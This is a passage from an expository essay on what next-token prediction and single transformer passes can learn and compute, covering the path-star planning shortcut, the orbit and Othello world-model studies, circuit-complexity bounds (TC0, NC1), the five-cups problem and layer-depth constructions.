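Since models are trained to give good probabilities rather than single guesses, the researchers ran a second game with 54 people. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so each round showed the true next token and one generated by a small model, and the player gave odds on which was the true one. The researchers estimated a human loss from these odds, and it was worse than the loss of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. This result is weaker evidence than the accuracy result because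 players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and people are generally poor at giving calibrated odds.

GPT-2 was nevertheless worse than people at writing coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing requires only one reasonable continuation, whereas prediction requires assigning probabilities to all the plausible ones. A model can lower its loss by learning how often a blog mentions a particular football club, or which punctuation a news site prefers. These details have little to do with whether a text makes sense, but they affect a large share of tokens. A model can therefore beat people on average through many small gains of this kind and still do worse on the few tokens that require following an argument. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-2, but this experiment gives no reason to think that passing the human level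 at prediction made them so, since much weaker models had already passed it.

### A shortcut past the plan

A common criticism of next-token predictors, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that this assumes a model that is already 99% accurate on each token, and that a program that checks the output and backtracks could correct such a model's errors. They are more concerned that training might fail to produce an accurate predictor at all, even on the same kind of problems it trained on.

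Their test is a path-finding puzzle on what they call a path-star graph. Several separate paths lead away from a central node, and the model has to find the one that ends at a given goal. With two paths of five nodes each, the graph might look like this:

7 → 31 → 12 → 58 → 4

7 → 66 → 23 → 90 → 15

The model is given the eight links in random order (12→58, 7→66, 90→15 and so on), followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 15. The correct answer is 7, 66, 23, 90, 15, which is easy to find by working backward from the goal. The only link into 15 comes from 90, and the only link into 90 comes from 23. Continuing backward leads to 66, which comes straight after the start, so 66 is the right first step.

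Standard training, however, supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model predicts 23, its input already includes 66 from the answer, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 66. The same lookup gives 90 and then 15, without any planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer.

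The shortcut fails only at the first step, where two links begin with 7. A model that uses only the shortcut has a loss of 0.69 there and none on the other three nodes, or 0.17 per node on average. The remaining loss comes from the one token that requires the plan, and it gives little information about how to find that plan. A chain of backward lookups with one wrong link leads to an arbitrary node, so the model would have to assemble the whole chain before its first prediction improved. With ten candidate operations for each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ chains to search, though the search is much smaller if the network already tends to repeat the same operation. When the later nodes still contribute to the loss, however, the model can learn the chain from them one link at a time.

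The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs until they got every training example right, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks were a small transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 large (a transformer already trained on web text), and Mamba, a recurrent network. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, they solved between 48.5% and 49.8%, no better than picking a path at random. With five paths, they solved 19% to 20%. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the networks nearly always followed the path from that node to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

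Two changes to the training helped. One was to reverse the answer, so that the model writes the goal first and works back to the start, which makes every step a simple lookup. The other, "teacherless" training, replaces the correct earlier tokens with identical dummy tokens. The model then has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 large solved the following shares of the test graphs:

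| Paths × nodes per path | Random choice | Standard training | Reversed answer | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 × 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 × 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 × 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The teacherless results matter most for the distinction between expressivity and learnability. To name the first node without seeing any of the answer, the network has to work out the path internally before it emits a token. GPT-2 large could do this on several of the graphs where standard training left it guessing. So the network had enough layers for those graphs, and the training method was at fault. The reversed answers do not show this, because they spread the work over several passes. Nor is teacherless training a general remedy. It failed completely on the longest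 and widest graphs, and the two networks trained from scratch learned almost nothing from it. (The small transformer managed only the simplest graph.)

Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test large models, and they note that a model that had already seen path-finding worked out step by step might learn the task easily. They don't know how often ordinary text contains this trap, but they suspect that fiction does, because an author has to decide on a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it. In Sutskever's detective novel, by contrast, the model sees all the clues before it has to name the culprit, so it could become good at naming culprits without learning to plant clues.

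Later methods have tried to avoid the path-star failure by changing what the model predicts or in what order. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) uses diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once, and connects the failure to a wider imbalance in which some parts of a problem are much harder to learn than others. Written-out reasoning can also avoid the failure, since a model that first writes the path backward can then copy it forward. Reinforcement learning can too, because it scores answers that the model has written itself instead of supplying the correct earlier tokens.

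### Orbits without gravity

In the path-star task, models that lack the needed ability give wrong answers on new puzzles. But a model can also predict new examples almost perfectly without learning the principle behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT (2025), tested this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicts positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His law also applies to problems other than predicting orbits.

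The team simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next coordinates. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it a little further, to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Its force predictions were poor.

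They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

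The model probably lacked some of the information it needed for the force test. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly depends on that mass. The Sun's slight wobble would reveal the mass, but the model read coordinates in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and even Jupiter moves the Sun by less than half a step. Missing information can't fully explain the failure, though, because the distances were easy to read from the coordinates, and still none of the five formulas contained the inverse square of the distance.

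The model also had little need for the law of gravity to predict its training data. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was a simple ellipse, and geometric rules like Kepler's were enough to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer missed gravity and argues that a network's built-in biases guide which model of the world it learns.

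The experiment shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about models trained on a large part of the internet. Their training text covers tides, satellites, falling apples and physics exams as well as orbits, and one law that applies to all of them lowers the loss more than a rule that works only for ellipses. That text also includes Newton's law, so it is hard to tell whether these models could have inferred the law without seeing it stated.

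### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a model of the world comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's pieces, so the legal moves depend on everything played so far. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board.

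The researchers then trained probes, small auxiliary models, to read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers, and the probes succeeded. When the researchers changed those numbers, the network's predicted moves changed too, so it was using the information to predict moves.

Some probes are flexible enough to work out the board on their own from raw information about the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reduced this worry by showing that a very simple probe, which only takes weighted sums, can recover the board. This worked because the probe described each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of as black, white or empty. Adding or subtracting the corresponding vectors changed the model's predictions in a controlled way. *Revisiting the Othello World Model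 Hypothesis* (2025) used about 133,000 championship games and 23.8 million synthetic ones, and also concluded that language models learn the structure of the game rather than just memorizing patterns.

Yet Vafa and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Othello. They tested how a trained model handles a new task, rather than reading its internal numbers. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few labeled games, and looked at how it labeled the rest. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that relies on the state of the board should treat two games alike if they lead to the same board, even when the moves came in a different order, and should usually treat different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70 on treating the same boards alike, about the same as an identical network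 with no earlier training on games (0.71). It scored lower than the untrained network on telling different boards apart (0.62 versus 0.84).

The models kept track of something closer to the set of legal moves than to the full board. When the team fine-tuned some of their Mamba networks to output the whole board, the networks often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. All the designs they tested were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. This fits the training objective, since the penalty for the next token depends only on which moves can come next. A piece in a corner of the board may matter ten moves later, but the network can reread the whole game then.

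The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from tests of different things. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever generated the data. Othello-GPT has a world model by that definition. Vafa and colleagues test whether the model builds on that state when it learns something new, which is closer to what people expect from understanding and to the working definition of general intelligence used here. They also cite a 2024 analysis in which an Othello model chose its moves using a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that together give the right result. A network that works this way could hold an accurate board, which a probe can read and an experimenter can edit, without having anything like the single set of rules that a person would use to learn a variant of the game.

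## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

Better training might have led the orbit and Othello models to better rules, but training can't help if no setting of a network's weights would perform the required computation. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they need, gives good reasons to think that a single pass through a transformer has such limits. The proofs translate the network into a circuit.

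### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a set of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each gate takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at once, so depth is the time a circuit takes when hardware is unlimited.

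Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. In the three circuit classes below, the size stays under some polynomial in n, such as n³. Depth is constant if it stays within the same limit for every n. The limit can be large, such as 1,000, as long as it is the same for ten bits and for ten billion.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
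|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs | Is every digit in a string a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Are more than half of the digits 1? |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, with gates of at most two inputs | Is a logical formula true, given a value for each variable? |
| P | Any program whose number of steps stays under a polynomial in n | What does a given circuit output on given inputs? |

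Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0 by showing that constant-depth circuits without majority gates need more than polynomially many gates to compute a majority. Most believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but no one has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 equals P is an open question.

A realistic circuit family must also be uniform, meaning that a single simple program can write out the circuit for any input length n. Without this condition, the circuit for length n could have the answer to the nth question built in, even when no computer program could work out the answer for every n.

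### Turning layers into gates

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in uniform TC0. Logarithmic precision means that, for a text of n tokens, the vector at each position takes up at most c · log₂ n bits, where c is a constant. With 1,024 tokens and c = 2, each vector has 20 bits, which is enough to store the position of any token but not the whole text.

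The proof first deals with operations that involve only one or two vectors at a time. Twenty bits can take 2²⁰ values, which is 1,024², or about a million. A circuit can have one AND gate to recognize each of these values, and one OR gate for each output bit, wired to the AND gates for which that bit should be 1. In general such a lookup table has n^c rows, which is a polynomial in n, and with the NOT gates it has a depth of 3. Multiplying, dividing, taking exponentials and even the whole feed-forward step all fit into tables like this. (The tables are only a device for the proof. For V4-Pro's vectors of about 115,000 bits, one would have 2^115,000 rows.)

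Attention averages values from up to n positions, and a table covering all of them at once would be far too large, so the circuit uses threshold gates instead. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, and a majority gate with some constant inputs added can do the same. To count the ones among 1,000 bits, a circuit can use 1,000 threshold gates, one for each k. If 640 of the bits are 1, the first 640 gates output 1 and the rest output 0, and a few more levels of gates convert the position of the last 1 into a binary number.

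To add numbers, the circuit counts their 1 bits, weighting each by its place value, so a bit worth 8 goes into each threshold gate eight times. When the numbers are long, the circuit cuts them into short blocks, adds up each block in this way and merges the totals. Its depth doesn't depend on how many numbers it adds.

Now the circuit can imitate a layer. It computes all the attention scores in parallel (depth 3), adds them up to get the total that the weights are divided by (depth d⊕, the depth of the adding circuit), scales every value by its weight (3), adds the scaled values (d⊕), and runs the feed-forward step (3). The embedding at the bottom takes another 3. For L layers this gives:

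Circuit depth = 3 + (9 + 2d⊕) · L

For 61 layers, the depth is 552 + 122d⊕ regardless of the text's length, though a longer text requires more gates. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a program with very little memory can write out these circuits, so the family is uniform.

Later work strengthened the theorem. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) put these transformers in a version of TC0 with a stricter uniformity condition. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the limit to softmax attention, the standard kind, with numbers whose bit length grows polynomially in n. A transformer with a fixed number of layers therefore stays within TC0 even at this higher precision.

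The paper also shows that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the prompt contains the circuit and its inputs. A 60-layer transformer with suitable weights could therefore follow instructions written as any such circuit up to 30 levels deep.

### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and someone rearranges them n times. The problem is to say where each cup ends up. Mathematicians call this the word problem for S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Suppose the cups start as A B C D E, and someone swaps the first and third, then the third and fifth, then the second and fourth. The row becomes C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C D E B A. The order of the swaps matters, because doing the first two in the opposite order would give E B A D C instead of C B E D A.

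A short program solves this in n steps by keeping track of the current arrangement. A parallel machine can take fewer steps because it can combine two successive rearrangements into one by looking up the result in a 120 × 120 table. It could merge 1,024 rearrangements into 512, then 256, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. That places the problem in NC1. Nobody has found a method that needs the same number of rounds at every length.

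Whether a light switch ends up where it started depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Threshold gates can count the flips, so this problem, known as parity, is in TC0. No one has found a similar shortcut for the five cups.

In 1989 David Barrington proved that rearrangements of five objects, such as cups, can encode every computation in NC1. To compute x AND y, his construction applies a rearrangement σ if x is 1, then another, τ, if y is 1, then undoes σ if x is 1, and finally undoes τ if y is 1. If either bit is 0, the steps cancel and the cups end up where they started. If both are 1, the cups may end up elsewhere, because the order of rearrangements matters.

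For example, let σ send the cups at places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, and let τ send them to places 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. If both bits are 1, the four moves together send the cups to places 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4, so every cup has moved. The cups therefore end up in new places exactly when x AND y is true.

The combined rearrangement has the same form as σ and τ (all five places form a single cycle), so it can serve as an input to the next gate. Adding a fixed rearrangement implements NOT. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth 10 becomes about a million rearrangements. A circuit of depth log₂ n becomes n² rearrangements, which is still polynomial. The method fails with four objects or fewer, because by the third level everything cancels even when both bits are 1.

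The five-cup problem is therefore NC1-complete, so a constant-depth solution to it would provide one for every problem in NC1. Together with the theorem about transformers, this implies that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups correctly at every length in a single pass, unless TC0 equals NC1.

The problem also appears in less artificial forms. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives three examples: a story in which five people trade coins, a Python program that swaps entries in a list, and a chess game. The chess game uses a rook and four queens, and each rearrangement of these pieces becomes a series of moves. The result applies to a notation that gives only the starting and target squares of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. According to *Can Vision-Language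 Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026), following five or more identical objects through a video is equally hard.

In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues point to phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann", in which each relation acts roughly like a rearrangement of the people. They also list other problems that probably lie outside TC0. One is evaluating a logical formula, such as (1 AND 0) OR NOT (1 AND 1), which is NC1-complete when the formula can have any length and depth of nesting.

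Graph connectivity, deciding whether a path links two points in a network, is probably harder still. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes how to draw the cup problem as a graph. The graph has five points for the starting places and five more after each rearrangement, with a line from each place to the one its cup moves to. A cup ends up at the final point connected to its starting point, so any method for deciding connectivity would also solve the cup problem.

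An example closer to everyday reasoning is deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". A program can do this by applying the rules repeatedly, but each new conclusion may depend on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal include this problem, called Horn-clause satisfiability, among those that transformers can't solve perfectly unless TC0 equals P.

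### The parallelism tradeoff

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries an internal state forward. In principle, one layer can track the cups through a sequence of any length by storing their current arrangement and updating it. But processing tokens one after another makes training slow. A transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage together, which is a large part of why developers can train it on trillions of tokens.

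Merrill and Sabharwal argue that the limit comes from the transformer's parallelism, and that any architecture as parallelizable will have similar limitations. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and introduced it as speculation. If they are right, adding weights to a network without adding layers increases the total computation per token but leaves the constraint in place. They also allow, without evidence, that the restriction could help by narrowing the range of functions that training has to search.

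State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, do not escape the tradeoff, although they update an internal state as a recurrent network does and can be trained in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that these models are confined to TC0, because their updates are simple enough for a constant-depth circuit to combine. In their experiments, neither state-space models nor transformers with a fixed number of layers learned to compose rearrangements of five objects, while a recurrent network learned to do so with one layer.

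The same paper also contains evidence against a strict version of the tradeoff. A modified state-space model, in which the matrix that updates the state depends on the current token, learned the task with a single layer and could still run largely in parallel. Letting depth grow with log n, instead of keeping it constant, seems to be enough, and this adds little running time on a parallel machine. Whether such models work well at the scale of large language models was an open question at the time.

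### What the limits depend on

Theorists have studied several versions of the transformer, and the limits differ. With hard attention, a position takes information only from the one position with the highest score. Averaging attention spreads the weight evenly over all positions that tie for the highest score. Softmax attention, which practically all real models use, gives some weight to every position. The bounds for a single pass, from the survey that Kolaitis and Sengupta published in August 2026 and from Chiang, are as follows:

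| Attention | Bits per number | Solvable problems lie in |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | No limit (any fraction) | AC0 |
| Averaging or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Averaging or softmax | Proportional to log n | TC0 |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | TC0 |

Constant precision is so restrictive because softmax attention can't give equal weight to every token in a very long text. In one common 16-bit format, a weight of one hundred-millionth rounds to zero, so an even average over a hundred million tokens would come out as zero. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, so the AC0 limit strictly applies to them. Theorists usually work with logarithmic precision anyway, which allows even averages and is not far from practice, since log₂ of a million tokens is about 20.

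The bounds also depend on width, the number of entries in each vector. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the width can grow polynomially in n, softmax transformers can solve every problem in AC0 with constant precision and every problem in TC0 with logarithmic precision. A real network has the same width for all texts, so the network may fall well short of TC0.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories, including AC0 and TC0, with what trained networks can do. None matched all the results. Theories built on hard attention predict that a transformer can't tell whether most digits in a string are 1, but small transformers learned to do this and kept doing it on longer strings. Parity is easy according to the TC0 theory, but the networks failed to fit even their training examples. Across the theories,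 predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy. That makes sense for TC0, because the theorem rules out problems outside the class but doesn't show that a transformer can solve, let alone learn, those inside it.

### The parity problem

The study of these limits began with parity. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proved that a transformer with hard attention can't decide whether a long string has an even number of ones. The proof sets a small share of the digits to values that attract high attention scores, so the first layer attends to those digits and ignores most of the rest. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on only a bounded number of the remaining digits. In a long enough string, flipping one of the ignored digits changes the correct answer but not the network's output.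 The same method shows that such a transformer can't check whether two kinds of brackets match, as in ([ ]).

For softmax attention he proved the weaker result that changing any one symbol except the last in a text of n symbols shifts the network's final output by at most a constant divided by n. Suppose this shifts a predicted probability by at most 10/n. With 1,000 digits, the network's probabilities for an odd string and its even neighbor then differ by at most 0.01, so the probability it gives the right answer can be little better than 0.505 on average. The penalty at 0.505 is 0.683, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. As strings get longer, the loss approaches that of guessing.

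In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak nevertheless constructed transformers that recognize parity. Strobl and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict Hahn. One construction answers correctly, but its confidence shrinks as the string gets longer, as Hahn's theorem requires. The other's confidence stays high, but its normalization step omits the small constant that real implementations add for numerical stability, so Hahn's assumptions don't hold. A single pass can therefore compute parity in principle, but only with finely balanced weights or an unusual design. In earlier experiments that Strobl and colleagues cite, transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 digits.

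Hahn could not prove that softmax transformers are unable to evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy. He explained that such a proof would also separate TC0 from NC1, which complexity theorists have failed to do for decades.

### A limit that needs no conjecture

For several years, researchers could prove limits on transformers only for very small cases, unless they relied on unproven assumptions. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single attention layer can't reliably compose functions when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Composing functions means looking up one answer and using it to look up another, such as finding a person's mother and then that woman's mother.

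In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the approach to any constant number of layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups. The prompt contains the lookup tables in reverse order of use, followed by a query. Each lookup uses the result of the previous one and a part of the query.

This order matters because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The network has to process the first table without information from the query about which entries will matter. Chen and colleagues describe the network as a line of players who each hold one part of the prompt and exchange messages once per layer. The players who hold the query and the small tables can collect only a limited number of bits about the larger ones. After L rounds, many versions of the largest table would have produced the same messages. The network has to give the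 same output for all of these versions, even though some have different correct answers.

The theorem covers networks in which H, the number of attention heads (separate attention computations) per layer, d, the numbers each head handles, and p, the bits per number, satisfy this condition:

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

No such network with L layers can perform the chain of L lookups on a prompt of n tokens. With one more layer, a network can do it using a number of weights that grows only as a power of log n. Depth therefore matters in itself, and a shallower network would have to be very wide to compensate. A transformer that could also attend to later positions would need only about log L layers, so part of the difficulty comes from restricting attention to earlier ones.

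The theorem is extremely weak when applied to real models. If the heads together handle 7,168 numbers of 16 bits each, the left side is about 115,000. With only one layer, the right side is the sixteenth root of n, so the condition holds only for prompts of about 10⁸¹ tokens or more. With two layers, the prompt must have over 10^1,000 tokens. Networks probably start to fail on much shorter prompts, but the proof doesn't show this.

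### How far the theorems reach

Apart from results like the one by Chen and colleagues, the case against a single pass assumes that certain complexity classes differ, which is probably true. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge, however, that nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. If TC0 turned out to equal P, the limits on tracking cups, evaluating formulas and applying rules would all disappear. Few complexity theorists expect this, so the assumption seems a reasonable basis for the objection.

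The limits also concern what happens as n grows without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when n is small, and they leave open where real networks would begin to fail. Strobl and colleagues defend studying unlimited lengths because a fixed maximum would reduce every problem to a finite list of cases and remove most differences between the classes, and because the maximum length of real prompts keeps increasing. Still, the theorems don't provide the calculation for inputs of bounded length that would show whether a network with dozens of layers can follow 50 swaps.

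Another common reservation is that the theorems are about worst cases. A network fails if it gets a single input wrong, so a network that fails could still be correct on nearly everything people ask. This reservation carries little weight for the five cups, because random sequences are about as hard as the worst ones. We can turn any difficult sequence into one that looks completely random by adding a random rearrangement after each step and undoing it at the start of the next. We can then work out the original result from the new one, so a network that was right on nearly all random sequences could solve the difficult ones too. However, the stories and programs people write are not random in this sense, and many of them may have shortcuts.

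All these limits apply to a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their setup doesn't cover a model that takes its own earlier output as input, as it does when generating a chain of thought.

TC0 circuits have constant depth, but they can sort, multiply and divide numbers of any length. To multiply, a threshold circuit computes all the partial products at once and adds them in constant depth, instead of carrying from one column to the next as in the schoolbook method. So if a model multiplies two ten-digit numbers without writing out any steps and gets the wrong answer, transformers' confinement to TC0 can't be the reason.

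## How much serial depth do real models have?

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines how many layers a transformer needs for an input of a given length. Its construction can track five cups through 50 swaps with at most 29 layers. The number of layers needed for this problem grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so a network with dozens of layers can handle surprisingly long sequences of swaps.

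### Four layers per doubling

Their theorem concerns regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading each string once. A machine for the light switch needs two states, and a machine for the cups needs 120, one per arrangement. Every symbol acts as a rule that sends each state to a next state, and two successive rules combine into one rule of the same kind. A network can therefore merge rules in pairs, as a parallel machine does with the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that four layers are enough for a round, with five more for the whole computation:

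Layers needed = 4 · ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

The brackets mean that the logarithm is rounded up. For 50 swaps it is 6, which gives 29 layers, and for 1,024 swaps it is 10, which gives 45. (A looped transformer has to use the same layers in every round, and its version takes eight layers per round plus nine at the end.)

They also gave a construction for graph connectivity. The network finds which pairs of points are joined by a path of at most 2 links in the first round, 4 in the second, 8 in the third, and so on. A pair is joined if one path leads from the first point to some middle point and another leads from there to the second, each within the previous round's limit. The previous round has already found these shorter paths. Each round takes two layers, and the rest of the computation takes 18.

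Solving both formulas for the input size shows what standard transformers of various depths could handle with suitable weights:

| Layers | A model with that many | Swaps of five cups | Points in a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | OLMo 7B | 64 | 128 |
| 61 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| 80 | Llama 3.1 70B | 262,144 | 2.1 billion |
| 93 | Kimi K3 | 4.2 million | 137 billion |

(For strings, the paper's introduction gives 107 symbols at 32 layers and 440,000 at 80. Those figures result from leaving out the rounding.)

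The graph column is unrealistic for a different reason. For a graph of n points, the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space. With a prompt of a million tokens, the network would run out of space at around 100 points, long before it ran out of layers. Some of the construction's attention heads also attend to later positions, which a language model's heads can't do.

Merging in pairs works for the cups because two combined rearrangements are no more complicated than one. Most computer programs don't have this property. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and a table that combined two of its steps would need a row for each. Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that logarithmic depth can't solve unless every problem in P has a very shallow circuit, which few theorists expect. These problems include evaluating a circuit described in the prompt and Horn-clause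 satisfiability. On these, four extra layers might let a model do only a few more steps instead of doubling the length it can handle.

### What trained networks managed

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements to test whether training finds such weights. They used the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, which are as hard to track as all 120. For each network shape, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position at which the network was still right at least 95% of the time.

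With the width fixed at 512, they varied the number of layers from 6 to 24. The results lay close to a line on which every doubling of the length costs 4.8 layers:

Layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, 6 layers can track 23 rearrangements, 12 layers can track 55 and 24 layers can track 313. The theorem guarantees only 16 for 24 layers. The trained networks only had to reach 95% accuracy, which is an easier target than the theorem's, but the gap is still large. It shows that the numbers in the table above are guaranteed minimums that trained networks can exceed.

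Adding width helped much less. When Merrill and Sabharwal kept the number of layers at six and raised the width from 128 to 1,024, each doubling added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of nearly 700 trillion to match the 24-layer one. This fits the theory that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in n.

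These networks were trained only on rearrangements. A language model would have to learn the method from whatever text the method helps it predict, and its layers must perform other computations at the same time. The experiment suggests that if a model with 80 layers loses track of five cups after 30 swaps, the architecture is probably not the cause, but it doesn't show that such a model will succeed.

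### Rounds of messages

Computer scientists had already studied a similar tradeoff in data centers, where a job is split among many machines and no machine has enough memory for the whole input. In each round, each machine can do any computation on the data it holds, and then the machines exchange messages. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (2024) that a transformer with R + 1 layers can imitate R such rounds, using attention to deliver the messages, and that the machines can imitate L layers in a number of rounds proportional to L.

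This connection carries both methods and limits over to transformers. A known method for the machines finds the separate pieces of a graph in a number of rounds proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between two points in the same piece, so a transformer can do it in about that many layers. In the other direction, specialists believe that the machines need on the order of log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. If they are right, no transformer of moderate width can do it in substantially fewer layers. (Sanford and colleagues let each position compute any function of its own vector, however complicated. That makes the limits stronger, but the methods may need more from each layer than a real one can provide.)

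They also designed a task that looks serial. In the string d b c d a c b a, the first hop starts at the last letter, a, goes back to the previous a, and moves to the letter after it, c. The same kind of hop leads from that c to d, and from that d to b. The network has to name the letter reached after k hops.

A network can follow k hops in far fewer than k layers by doubling the number of hops it covers at each layer. Every position first finds where one hop leads. In the next layer, it looks up where its target's hop leads, which gives its own two-hop target. The following layers extend this to four hops, then eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that depth proportional to log k is enough, and that efficient transformers can't do with less. The networks they trained followed the same threshold and had learned a similar method. Recurrent networks can't solve the task efficiently, because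 they read the string only once and can't keep every possible hop in a small memory.

The doubling depends on preparing the jumps in advance. In the chain of lookups that Chen and colleagues studied, the model can prepare little, because each step needs part of a query that comes last. It therefore needs about one layer per lookup. The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to the depth it needs unless we also know whether the steps can be combined.

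### Counting single operations

Layers are an awkward unit of serial depth because a layer has no standard contents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore counted operations with at most two inputs, such as adding two numbers, multiplying them, or applying a function to a single number (for example, setting negative values to zero). Adding n numbers takes log₂ n operations in a row, rounded up.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 operations. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1), adds the products in two rounds (2), and sets negative results to zero (1), for a total of 4. The output takes one parallel multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a total of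 3. The longest chain therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 operations.

They did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Operations in a row, at most | Per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text accounts for only 340 of the 11,662 operations, even though the text can run to 131,072 tokens.

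All of these figures are upper bounds, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest one. The small network, for example, has a true depth of 1, not 9. With its weights fixed, it turns one number into another, and the graph of its output consists of straight segments. The counting rules allow any such function as a single operation. A large model takes in thousands of numbers and can't be reduced to one operation this way, but its true depth may still be well below 11,662.

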